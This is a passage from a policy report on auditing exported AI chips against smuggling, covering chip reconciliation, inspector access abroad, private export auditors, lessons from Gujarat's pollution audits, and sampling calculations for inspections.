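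In the second stage, the auditor establishes whether the goods traveled as declared, using the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's arrival report. Import declarations from the receiving country's customs service would also help, if its government will share them. Matching records are the strongest evidence when different parties made them, because matching documents from the buyer's own office may all come from one false spreadsheet.

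### A reconciliation for 10,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia receives 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers. A year later, an auditor wants to know how many chips should still be there.

Some of the chips will have failed. A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that a computing center with 1,056 advanced Nvidia GPUs physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. That is only about five chips, so the rate at other sites could be quite different, but it would mean 45 failures a year among 10,000 chips. In this invented example, the company sends 30 of the failed chips to the manufacturer for replacement and says it scrapped the other 15. It also returns 25 surplus servers to the seller and moves 100 to its second approved site.

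| Event | Change in chips | Balance at the first site | Chips confirmed by the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000, by the carrier and the seller |
| Failed chips sent to the manufacturer | −30 | 9,970 | 30 |
| Replacements received | +30 | 10,000 | 30 |
| Failed chips scrapped | −15 | 9,985 | 0; no recycler's certificate |
| Surplus servers returned to the seller | −200 | 9,785 | 200 |
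| Servers moved to the second site | −800 | 8,985 | 720 |

The auditor counts 8,985 chips at the first site, as expected. But the second site has received only 720 of the 800 chips sent there, and nobody can prove that the 15 scrapped chips reached a recycler. That leaves 95 chips unaccounted for, even though the site the auditor visited has every chip it should. The CNAS proposal would not have required the company to report the move, because it covers only moves of more than 100 servers and the company moved exactly 100.

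The 80 chips missing from the transfer are in ten servers, which may be on a truck or in a warehouse. The auditor should therefore compare all the records as of a single date and ask the carrier for the waybills. If the carrier never collected the servers, the company will have to account for them another way.

Checking serial numbers can reveal problems that a count would miss, but it also raises false alarms. If the company forgot to register its 30 replacements, the auditor would find 30 unregistered chips in the racks, and 30 registered ones would appear to be missing. The manufacturer's repair records would quickly explain the mismatch. If someone had swapped 30 genuine chips for replicas, the total would also be correct, but there would be no repair records to explain the mismatch.

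### Forged papers and indirect sales

A smuggler can forge an invoice or a receiving log, and Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as useful mainly against opponents of low to moderate sophistication. They suggest that language models could do much of the reviewing. That would make contradictions between documents easier to find, but a careful forger produces documents that agree with each other. The better defense is for the auditor to get each record from the party that issued it, such as the waybill from the carrier and the repair history from the manufacturer, rather than accept the buyer's copies.

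Indirect sales are harder to deal with. A few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. American manufacturers are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the reseller would divert the chips. Foreign resellers are liable under American law, but BIS may not be able to get their records without help from the government where they operate.

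Avellar and Grunewald therefore conclude that document checks are most practical for direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries. This leaves out much of the trade through small resellers, which CNAS considers one of the two most likely routes for large-scale smuggling. A register would narrow the gap if manufacturers and distributors sold only to companies that agreed to report the next sale. A reseller willing to break export law would probably break that agreement too, but the chip would stay in the register under that reseller's name, so BIS would know whom to ask for it.

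BIS could start filling a register from the reports it already requires on license-exempt sales to American-owned companies in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries it added in November 2026. Holders of older stock would have to make a one-time declaration, and those with smuggled chips would have a strong incentive to omit them.

### Who could see the register

A complete register would show where the world's most valuable computing hardware is and who is buying it. Competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services would want that information. Existing records are confidential. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't publish license application information unless the Commerce Secretary or the Under Secretary who heads the agency approves. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see the electronic export filings, but the public can't.

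Private auditors would need access to some of this, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure platform for sharing it. An auditor assigned to one site in Malaysia would need the entries for that site and for chips that had moved into or out of it, but not a competitor's inventory in Brazil.

A customs officer or a buyer of used servers needs to know only whether a chip was registered for sale or reported missing. They could enter its serial number and find out without seeing the owner's name or address. BIS could also publish totals by country, along with the share of registered chips that an inspector had verified in the past year. Where one company owns nearly all the chips in a country, BIS would have to combine that country's figures with those of other countries to avoid revealing the company's stock.

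## Securing the right to enter and choosing the auditor

An auditor with a complete chip register still has to get into the data center. American export rules continue to apply to a chip abroad, but American officials have no power to search a building in Malaysia. They need the consent of the company that runs the site and, in practice, at least the tolerance of the Malaysian government.

The choice of auditor affects how easy it is to get that consent. A government that turns away American officials might allow a visit from a local employee of an international inspection firm. But if the inspected company chooses and pays the firm, the firm has a reason to overlook missing chips.

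### Consent from the buyer

BIS can make access a condition of a license, much as it required validated end users to let American officials review their records on site. The buyer must then agree before it gets the chips, and refusing entry later breaks the terms of the sale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements when it approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

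A license condition doesn't cover chips that needed no license at the time of sale, including the large stocks already in Malaysia and Singapore. It also binds only the buyer. Cloud companies often rent space in data centers that other firms own, so a license should require the building's owner to agree to inspections as well.

BIS could instead offer a *license exception*, a standing permission to export without applying for a license, to buyers that accept audits. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues for such bargains, in which companies get easier access to allied and neutral markets by adopting safeguards. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule included a bargain of this kind, under which a company could become a "national" validated end user only if it showed that it could verify its chips had not left the intended country.

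An exception helps buyers only where they would otherwise need a license and find one slow or hard to get. The November 2026 rule therefore made this approach more useful in Malaysia and Singapore, but BIS has little to offer most buyers in Europe. A smuggler could also avoid the audit by applying for an ordinary license, unless BIS put similar conditions in those licenses.

### The 2004 agreement with China

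A buyer's consent is not enough if its government objects. China was the main example in the supercomputer years, and BIS continued to complain about China's lack of cooperation with end-use checks, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*. In April 2004 the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters, known as the *End-Use Visit Understanding*, that set out procedures for visits and a way for the two sides to discuss problems.

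Under the agreement, the United States would get its visits, and the Commerce Department hoped they would lead to more high-technology exports, according to its summary of that month's trade talks, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004). USINFO (2004), a US government news service, reported that Kenneth Juster, then the head of BIS, told Congress that officials could now make more than 20 high-priority inspections and that verified Chinese companies would become eligible for more licensed goods.

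By October, Juster said the inspectors had met no resistance and found no diversion. But according to USINFO, they were visiting sites on a schedule the two governments had worked out in April. Companies could have had months to prepare, so the clean results were weak evidence that no diversion had occurred.

A US diplomatic cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, describes one visit made under the understanding. An American company wanted to sell four heat exchangers, worth $972,500, to a chemical company in Zhejiang province. On August 8, 2006, the American export control officer asked the Chinese ministry to arrange a pre-license check. The ministry replied on August 24 and set the visit for August 31. One of its officials went along.

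A 23-day delay does little harm when the goods are still in America and the officer is only checking whether the buyer is genuine. It would matter much more in an audit of chips already delivered, because in three weeks a company could bring back servers it had lent out or build replicas of those it had sold.

The understanding made visits a routine part of high-technology trade. But two years after signing it, the two governments still described its full implementation as "essential" to that trade, according to BIS (2006). The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General blamed the more recent backlog of checks in China mainly on BIS's own management.

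Pressure on companies may also have helped. At the start of fiscal 2023, BIS announced that companies could face trade restrictions if their government blocked checks. It approved almost four times as many verifications that fiscal year as in the year before, although China also lifted its pandemic travel controls that year.

Cooperation may be getting harder. In 2026 China used a blocking law to tell its companies to ignore certain American sanctions on oil refineries. Fisher-Owens, an expert, told the sanctions research firm Kharon that the law made cooperation harder, though some Chinese companies would still cooperate to please American or European suppliers.

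An agreement on chip audits with Malaysia or Singapore would need more specific terms than a promise to cooperate. It should limit notice to a day or two and let inspectors return to the same site and test chips as well as look at them. The host government could still send an official along, provided the official learned the address only on the day of the inspection.

### Inspection by the importing state

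The importing state can avoid the problem of foreign inspectors by auditing the chips itself. Malaysia moved toward this in July 2025, when its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. Companies must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. The rule gives Malaysia its own legal grounds to stop a shipment, but it covers only chips being shipped and doesn't provide for counting those in data centers. Smugglers who label servers as something else also won't apply for a permit.

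In February 2025 Singaporean prosecutors used fraud laws to charge three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up, after police and customs officers had raided 22 locations. Singapore's government says it has no obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier is a crime under its own law.

The case shows the main advantage of relying on the importing state. Singapore's police can search an office and seize its records, which BIS can't do there. But police need grounds to suspect a local crime, and a standing audit covers companies that nobody suspects. Malaysia or Singapore would have to require holders of AI chips to register the chips and admit inspectors before its own inspectors could run such an audit.

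The importing state also has its own interests. Malaysia and Singapore want investment in data centers, and an official who finds 5,000 missing chips may embarrass a large local employer. The United States could ask to send an observer. It could also ask for each chip's attestation to go directly to a server both governments can read, so it would not have to rely on the local inspector's count.

### Objections to foreign inspectors

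Host governments have often objected to American inspections on sovereignty grounds, as India did over its Cray supercomputer and China did over end-use checks. The usual reply is that nobody has to buy the chips and a seller may attach conditions to a sale. This is a good answer to a company, but a weaker one to a government that sees foreign officials enforcing foreign law on its territory. Letting a host official lead the visit, or using a private auditor with local staff, would address more of this concern.

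Companies may worry more about trade secrets. An auditor who walks through a data center learns how many chips it has and how the operator arranges them, and one who examines the bills learns who the customers are. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem through *managed access*, which lets a site cover displays, log off computers and put away sensitive papers before inspectors enter. A chip auditor could work under similar rules, because serial numbers and attestations don't reveal what a customer is computing. It is harder to check customers while protecting secrets, so the auditor might examine customer files on the company's premises and take away only the findings.

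The fear of espionage has some historical basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. A government that remembers this will not accept assurances alone. It could insist that inspectors bring only equipment on an agreed list, let local experts examine that equipment beforehand, and never connect it to a customer's systems. These rules would also protect the operator from an auditor working for a competitor.

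Finally, buyers could turn to other suppliers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raises the possibility that American oversight and monitoring features built into chips will push customers toward chipmakers in Europe and Israel. Buyers might value freedom from American enforcement enough to choose European or Israeli chips even if they were not technically better.

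This objection is a reason to keep audits cheap and predictable, but not a strong reason to avoid them while Nvidia's best chips have few good substitutes. It is already stronger for less powerful chips, which buyers can replace more easily.

### BIS, the exporter or the importing state

BIS has the strongest legal position of the possible auditors. It can see confidential export filings and deny future licenses. It also has no financial interest in finding that every chip is in place. Avellar and Grunewald would let an exporter's own staff check documents, but they reserve physical and video inspections for BIS or a BIS-accredited auditor.

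BIS has limited capacity for inspections. An earlier proposal in ChinaTalk would have had it make 5,000 chip inspections a year, more than three times the number of end-use checks it made for all goods in fiscal 2024. BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, but GAO found that it had no long-term workforce plan. Hiring more officers also wouldn't secure entry to countries whose governments object to American officials.

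The exporter knows the hardware best. Nvidia can tell which serial numbers it shipped and can stop supplying a customer that won't open its boxes, as it did with Megaspeed. But an exporter also wants more orders, which gives it a reason not to look closely. It may have another, because knowing about a planned diversion would make it liable. BIS guidance forbids exporters to "self-blind" by avoiding such information, but it is hard to prove that a company deliberately failed to ask.

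Some chip companies have made little use of their position. A Senate subcommittee found that some of the largest semiconductor manufacturers did not audit all their distributors every year, and that others did no routine export-control audits of their distributors, according to Secretariat's *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025).

More audits would not necessarily help. *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on a New York University site, argues that easy, scripted audits of every distributor will have no appreciable effect if a few bad actors carry out most diversion, and it favors thorough audits of the riskiest companies. That approach suits an exporter with a small compliance team, but smugglers will try to look like low-risk customers. A standing audit program should therefore visit everyone at some minimum rate and put any additional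 effort into the suspicious cases.

The importing state has the police powers that BIS and the exporter lack, but it may not share their aims. The best choice of auditor can also vary by country. Stein (2024) compared nine auditing regimes to draw lessons for AI and found that the right division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry and the conditions of the audit.

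### The export-auditor proposal

In March 2026, Aarne and Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a new kind of private company to do most of the visiting. Under their proposal, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, importers of certain classes of exports would have to hire an independent, for-profit *export auditor*. BIS would accredit and oversee these firms but would not usually visit the data centers itself.

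For a Malaysian cloud company buying 10,000 chips, the process would work roughly like this:

1. BIS requires an audit, either as a condition of the company's license or in return for an exemption from licensing.
2. The company hires a firm from BIS's accredited list.
3. The firm submits an audit plan, and BIS approves it or asks for changes.
4. The firm makes random visits to the data center, compares the number of servers with the number it expects, and examines a few servers closely.
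5. If it finds evidence of a violation, it reports this to BIS, which decides whether to investigate.
6. If the firm fails to carry out its plan, BIS can penalize it.

Aarne and Grunewald suggest several types of company that could do the audits. Large accounting firms already audit businesses around the world, and inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV check industrial goods. New firms could specialize in chips. Aarne and Grunewald would also let manufacturers apply, which is harder to justify. Nvidia, for example, would be checking whether its own customers had broken the law, and it would learn how many of a competitor's chips they owned.

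Auditing capacity would grow with sales. If Malaysia bought twice as many chips, its importers would hire more auditors, and BIS would not have to wait for Congress to fund more inspectors. Auditing firms could also develop cheaper methods than visits. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that the audits would cost about 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price.

They estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. They point out that BIS has relevant experience from its validated end user programme, in which it vets companies, reads their reports, coordinates site visits and revokes approvals.

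That estimate may be optimistic. Private auditors would take over much of the travel, but BIS would still have to read their reports and act on bad results, and it already falls behind on this kind of desk work. A small team could manage if every report arrived in a standard format and software flagged the late and contradictory ones.

Private firms would not get access everywhere either. In Malaysia, their local staff would attract less attention than American officials, but China might treat such staff as agents of a foreign government. In 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five local employees. An audit firm would hesitate to send staff to a Chinese data center without the government's explicit permission.

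A more general problem is that the importer would choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor that reported missing chips would probably lose the client, and other importers might avoid it too. An auditor known for asking few questions could win business from both smugglers and honest companies that wanted less trouble. Aarne and Grunewald expect auditors to compete on efficiency while meeting BIS's standards. That works only if BIS can tell whether a cheap audit was done carefully.

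### What happened to auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, the state required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The board certified auditors every two years and could ban those who filed false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid on average about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, although a proper one often cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

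In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board in 2009 and 2010 to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. The rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
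- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

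To measure how honestly auditors had reported under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. For particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, the auditors had put only 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

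Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where they were randomly assigned and faced re-checks, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

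The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 percent reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

The reason seems to be that the board mostly reserved threats of severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest audits were therefore a threat mainly to the worst polluters. Chip audits would similarly change little if BIS failed to act on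 the reports.

The trial does not show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but that comparison was not randomized. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the engineers doing the re-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

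Gujarat adopted part of the package in 2015, after its High Court approved the change. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But as of 2019 the state had not introduced independent on-site re-checks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which had supported the research. No official explained why, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, could be responsible. Two other Indian states studied the reform and did not adopt it.

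### Which safeguards the chip proposal lacks

The export-auditor proposal resembles Gujarat's old system more than the one that worked. The comparison below uses the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's published summary of the proposal.

| Feature | Gujarat before the trial | Gujarat trial | Export-auditor proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves auditors | The pollution board | The pollution board | BIS, which also approves audit plans |
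| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The importer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a market price | A central fund, at a fixed price | The importer, at a market price |
| Independent re-checks | No routine ones | 20 percent of readings, unannounced | None in the summary |
| Pay linked to accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year | None in the summary |
| Penalty for bad work | Loss of certification | Loss of certification | BIS penalties for not carrying out the plan |

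Accreditation and penalties did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat, because the board had no routine way to catch them lying. A penalty for failing to carry out the audit plan has the same weakness, because an auditor could make every visit in the plan, accept a bribe and falsely report that all the chips were there.

Chip auditors may do better than the Gujarat auditors did. A company like SGS has a worldwide reputation to lose, while many of the Gujarat firms were small. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with a few large auditors can create better incentives, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without oversight. Chips are also easier to re-check than pollution, which varies from day to day. A chip's serial number stays the same, and a register would show whether the chip had moved since the auditor's visit.

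But auditors of AI chips would face a much greater temptation than those in Gujarat, where the fixed fee was about $900. A large order of AI chips can double in price on resale, so a smuggler could afford to offer an auditor far more than they would earn in years of honest work. Random assignment would make it harder to arrange a bribe in advance, but would not prevent one after the auditor arrived. Auditors should therefore work in pairs, and the chips' attestations should go straight to BIS so that the auditors can't alter them.

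BIS could accredit private auditing firms, as Aarne and Grunewald propose, but assign them to importers at random, excluding any firm that also sells consulting services to the importer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit large data centers with complicated records.

Central payment might need action by Congress. The Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging fees for license applications and other authorizations, so importers might have to pay a set fee into an account managed by an independent body. Auditors would still compete for accreditation but could no longer win clients by charging less or being lenient.

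BIS's own officers would be most useful re-checking the auditors' work. If they repeated one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsified five reports would have about a 67 percent chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8⁵), rising to 89 percent for ten false reports. The officers would need to arrive unannounced and within days of the auditor, since a company with a few weeks' warning could replace missing chips.

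## How many sites and chips to inspect

Auditors can't be at every data center all the time or examine every chip at a large site. An audit programme therefore has to decide how often to visit each site and how many chips to check there. Both numbers depend on the target *detection probability*, the chance of noticing a given diversion within a stated time. A common target below is 95 percent within six months.

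### Random visits

Suppose an audit office rolls a 60-sided die for each data center every morning and sends auditors whenever it shows a one. Each site gets a visit every two months on average, but nobody can predict the date. The chance that a site goes 180 days without a visit is (59/60)^180, or about 5 percent. If a company sold its chips, auditors would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of arriving within six months and finding them gone.

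More generally, if visits come at random at an average rate of *r* a month, then

*chance of at least one visit in t months = 1 − e^(−rt)*

where *e* is about 2.718. Reaching 95 percent in six months takes an *r* of about 0.5, or six visits a year. At that rate, the chance of a visit is 11 percent within a week of the diversion, 39 percent within a month and 78 percent within three months. A smuggler who can get chips to China in a week will therefore usually finish before anyone comes. Random visits are much better at revealing a diversion than at stopping the shipment.

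Whether 95 percent is high enough depends on what a smuggler could gain and lose. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a study of how to find hidden AI chips, uses a standard rule from inspection theory. A rational actor won't cheat if the chance of getting caught is above *gain / (gain + penalty)*, assuming that anyone caught also loses the gain.

The order of chips that cost about $50 million resold for $103 million, a gain of $53 million before expenses. By this rule, a $100 million penalty would deter the seller if the chance of getting caught was above 35 percent. If the seller was a shell company that could pay only $5 million, the chance would have to be above 91 percent. A target of 95 percent therefore makes sense mainly because penalties may be hard to collect.

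### Testing the 70-inspection estimate

In their export-auditor proposal, Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips.

Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, at about $3,000 each. If auditors visited every site equally often, 70 a month would be enough for 140 sites with about 7,000 chips each. These figures, which Aarne and Grunewald don't give, come from dividing their totals and applying the formula above. Their own estimate assumes auditors visit sites with more chips more often.

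Visiting large sites more often than small ones saves a lot of work, but it makes diversion from small sites harder to detect. Take again a hypothetical country where ten data centers hold 9,000 chips each and 200 small buyers hold 50 each. Visiting all 210 sites every two months would take 105 visits a month. If the goal is a 95 percent chance of discovering the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, auditors could meet it with as few as about 35 visits a month, going to each data center roughly every month and each small buyer every eight months. But that 95 percent is an average across all chips, and the chance would be 99.7 percent at a data center and only 52 percent at a small buyer. Smugglers' shell companies would mostly be among the small buyers, so BIS should set a minimum visit rate for them as well as a target for the average chance of discovery across all chips.

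An estimate of $3,000 a visit looks too low. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), an earlier plan for chip inspections, put the full cost of one BIS employee at about $300,000 a year, or roughly $1,300 per working day. At that rate, $3,000 pays two people for little more than a day. Local auditors might be cheaper, but they would also have to prepare, travel and write a report. If two people each spent four days on a visit, their time would cost about $10,000, and travel and equipment could bring the total to $15,000.

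The number of sites matters even more. The table shows original calculations for a million chips, with six random visits a year to each site.

| Sites | Chips per site | Visits a year | Cost at $3,000 a visit | Cost at $15,000 a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | About 7,000 | 840 | $2.5 million | $12.6 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | $18 million | $90 million |

Aarne and Grunewald call their cost estimate an upper bound because auditors would have an incentive to find cheaper methods. That seems too confident, since the true cost could be many times higher if the chips are at more sites or visits take longer than they assume.

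Their main conclusion still holds, though. They equate $2.5 million with 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase value, which implies a price of $50,000 per chip. At that price, even $90 million a year would be only 0.18 percent of what a million chips cost. Finding enough auditors could be harder than paying them, because 6,000 visits is four times the number of end-use checks BIS makes in a year for all goods.

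### Random dates or a fixed schedule

Visiting each site on a fixed six-month schedule would require far fewer auditors. 140 sites would need 280 visits a year instead of 840, and auditors would reach every site within six months of a diversion, instead of 95 percent of them.

But the company would know when inspectors were coming. It could sell chips the day after a visit and have almost six months to disappear, or it could borrow replacements before the next visit. If visits were fully random, the day after an inspection would be as risky for a smuggler as any other day.

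A compromise would be to visit each site once a quarter on a random date. Any six-month period contains at least one full quarter, so no diversion could go six months without a visit. This would take 560 visits a year for 140 sites. A company visited in the first week of January could feel safe until April, so auditors should sometimes make a second visit in the same quarter. Doing this 25% of the time would bring the total to 700 visits a year, still fewer than with fully random dates.

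### How many chips to check at one site

Once inside, auditors can check a random sample of the chips on the register. Nuclear inspectors have long used a formula for the size of such a sample, which the IAEA (2022) gives in its safeguards glossary:

*n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))*, rounded up

- *n* is the number of items to check.
- *N* is the number of items that should be there.
- *β* (beta) is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, so 0.05 for a detection probability of 95 percent.
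- *d* is the smallest number of missing or fake items that the inspectors want to be able to detect.

Inspectors need to sample only one missing chip to know that something is wrong. If they check *n* of *N* chips, each missing chip has a 1 − *n*/*N* chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all *d* missing chips are left out is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

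*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, applies this to a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies. To divert the amount of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA wants to detect, someone would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. Checking five assemblies at random is enough for a 50 percent chance of finding a dummy.

The same formula gives these results for a site that should hold 10,000 AI chips:

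| Chips missing | Chips to check for 95 percent detection | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 582 | 5.8% |
| 8 | 3,124 | 31% |

The formula can slightly overestimate the number of checks needed. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, Krieger and Burr found that it gives at most three more checks than an exact calculation in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards.

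Sampling therefore needs few checks to find a large diversion but many to find a small one. For large losses, the number of checks depends on the share of chips missing, not on the size of the site. Detecting the loss of 5,000 chips out of 100,000 also takes 60 checks.

Somebody has to choose *d*, and chips have no natural threshold like the amount of material needed for one bomb. CNAS cites a smuggler who reportedly handled a single order of 2,400 H100s. A programme designed to detect 500 missing chips would probably catch a loss of that size if the chips all came from one site. But in its 2023 plan, CNAS argued that smuggling into China should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one AI lab needs. Keeping it that low would require much larger samples.

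The 95 percent target is stricter than nuclear practice. According to Geist, the IAEA's target is 90 percent for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and 50 percent for low-enriched uranium. At 90 percent, auditors looking for 500 missing chips would need 46 checks instead of 60.

### Losses spread over many sites

A company with ten sites of 10,000 chips could take 50 chips from each instead of 500 from one. The IAEA (1982) shows in a manual on inspection statistics that splitting a loss between groups of material doesn't help the diverter if inspectors sample each group as though the whole loss were there. The same is true of sites. With 60 checks at each, auditors would have a 26 percent chance of noticing the loss at a given site, but a 95 percent chance of noticing it at one or more of the ten. If they visited only five of the sites, the chance of noticing it at all would fall to 78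 percent.

The 2023 CNAS plan extended this idea to sampling individual chips from a worldwide register. By its calculation, 229 random checks would give 90 percent confidence of detecting 10,000 missing chips in a stock of a million. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise argues that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough, because training a leading AI model takes so many chips.

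That argument holds for very large losses, but smugglers can assemble a large cluster in China from many small orders. The 229 checks would have a 42 percent chance of detecting a loss of 2,400 chips and only a 2 percent chance of detecting a loss of 100. The checks would also be scattered over many sites, and sending auditors abroad to look at one chip would be wasteful. CNAS suggested that owners could mail in the selected chips instead.

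### Why servers are the practical unit

An H100 server holds eight chips, but a random sample of 60 chips would be spread across almost 60 servers. Opening a server is most of the work, and the auditor can then check the other seven chips with little extra work. It therefore makes more sense to sample servers and check every chip inside.

A site with 10,000 chips has 1,250 servers of eight chips each. If someone removed 500 chips by taking whole servers, 63 servers would be missing, and auditors would need to open 59 of the 1,250 to have a 95 percent chance of noticing. They would need to open 436 if 50 chips, or seven servers, were missing, and 1,188, nearly all of them, if only one server were missing.

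CNAS estimated that staff would need under ten minutes to inspect one mailed-in chip. If a server also took ten minutes, inspecting 59 servers would take almost ten hours, or about five hours for two people working separately. Inspecting 436 servers would take more than 70 hours. Opening a running server could easily take longer, so routine visits will probably have to concentrate on detecting large losses.

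These calculations assume the smuggler took whole servers, the hardest case to detect. If the smuggler instead removed one chip from each of 500 servers, auditors would need to open only eight servers, provided they checked every chip inside.

Servers of different sizes need separate samples. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) point out in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* that the nuclear method assumes every item in a group holds the same amount of material. Suppose a site has 900 eight-chip servers and 39 large racks with 72 chips each, about 10,000 chips in all. If auditors treated these as 939 equal units, they would check 58 under the formula. But a company could sell 500 chips by removing seven racks, and the auditors would have only a 36 percent chance of noticing. Sampling 42 servers and 14 racks separately would restore the chance to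 95 percent with two fewer checks.

### Fakes, warnings and faulty registers

An auditor can inspect a fake server without realizing it is fake. The IAEA therefore treats detection as requiring both selecting a bad item and recognizing it. Suppose a company has replaced 63 of its 1,250 servers with dummies, and auditors recognize half of the dummies they open. Checking 59 servers would then give a 78 percent chance of detection, compared with 95 percent if auditors recognized every dummy. Doubling the sample to 118 would bring the chance back to 95 percent.

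But that works only if the auditor has an independent chance of spotting each dummy. If the dummies are all alike and can pass the auditor's test, opening all 1,250 servers would reveal none of them. The auditor would need a better test, such as attestation.

Advance warning of visits can reduce the chance of detection just as much. If a company learned of half the visits early enough to bring its chips back, only the other half could reveal that chips were missing, and the chance of detection within six months would fall from 95 to 78 percent. If it learned of every visit, the chance would be close to zero however often auditors came. Auditors should also wait until they arrive to choose which servers to inspect, because a company that saw the list in advance would know where to put its genuine chips. A company with several sites could move the same servers between them, so auditors should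 sometimes visit all its sites on the same day.

Auditors also can't sample chips that the register leaves out. If the register omits a fifth of a country's chips, the programme might have a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss among the registered chips, but a smuggler would sell unregistered ones.

Searching for unregistered chips at random takes far more visits. Parshall considers a secret AI training run spread over about 130 hidden clusters of 16 chips each in the United States, where about 235,000 commercial and industrial sites use enough electricity to hide such a cluster. Parshall estimates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster within two years, if inspectors always recognized one when they visited. That number is manageable, since the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

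The number of inspections needed rises quickly when there is less to find. For a smaller training run with 13 clusters, Parshall estimates about 24,000 inspections a year. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single hidden warehouse, inspectors would have to visit 95 percent of the buildings where it could be. Random visits are therefore a poor way to look for one smuggler's unregistered stock in Malaysia, where American auditors would also have no right to enter most buildings.

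Errors in the register can also make an honest company look guilty. If a company forgot to register 30 replacement chips at a site with 10,000 chips, each in a different server, an auditor who opened 59 servers would have a 77 percent chance of finding at least one. By comparison, the IAEA generally keeps the false alarm probability of its statistical tests very low, for example at 1 percent. Auditors should therefore check a mismatch against the manufacturer's repair records before reporting a violation.

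### Choosing sites by risk

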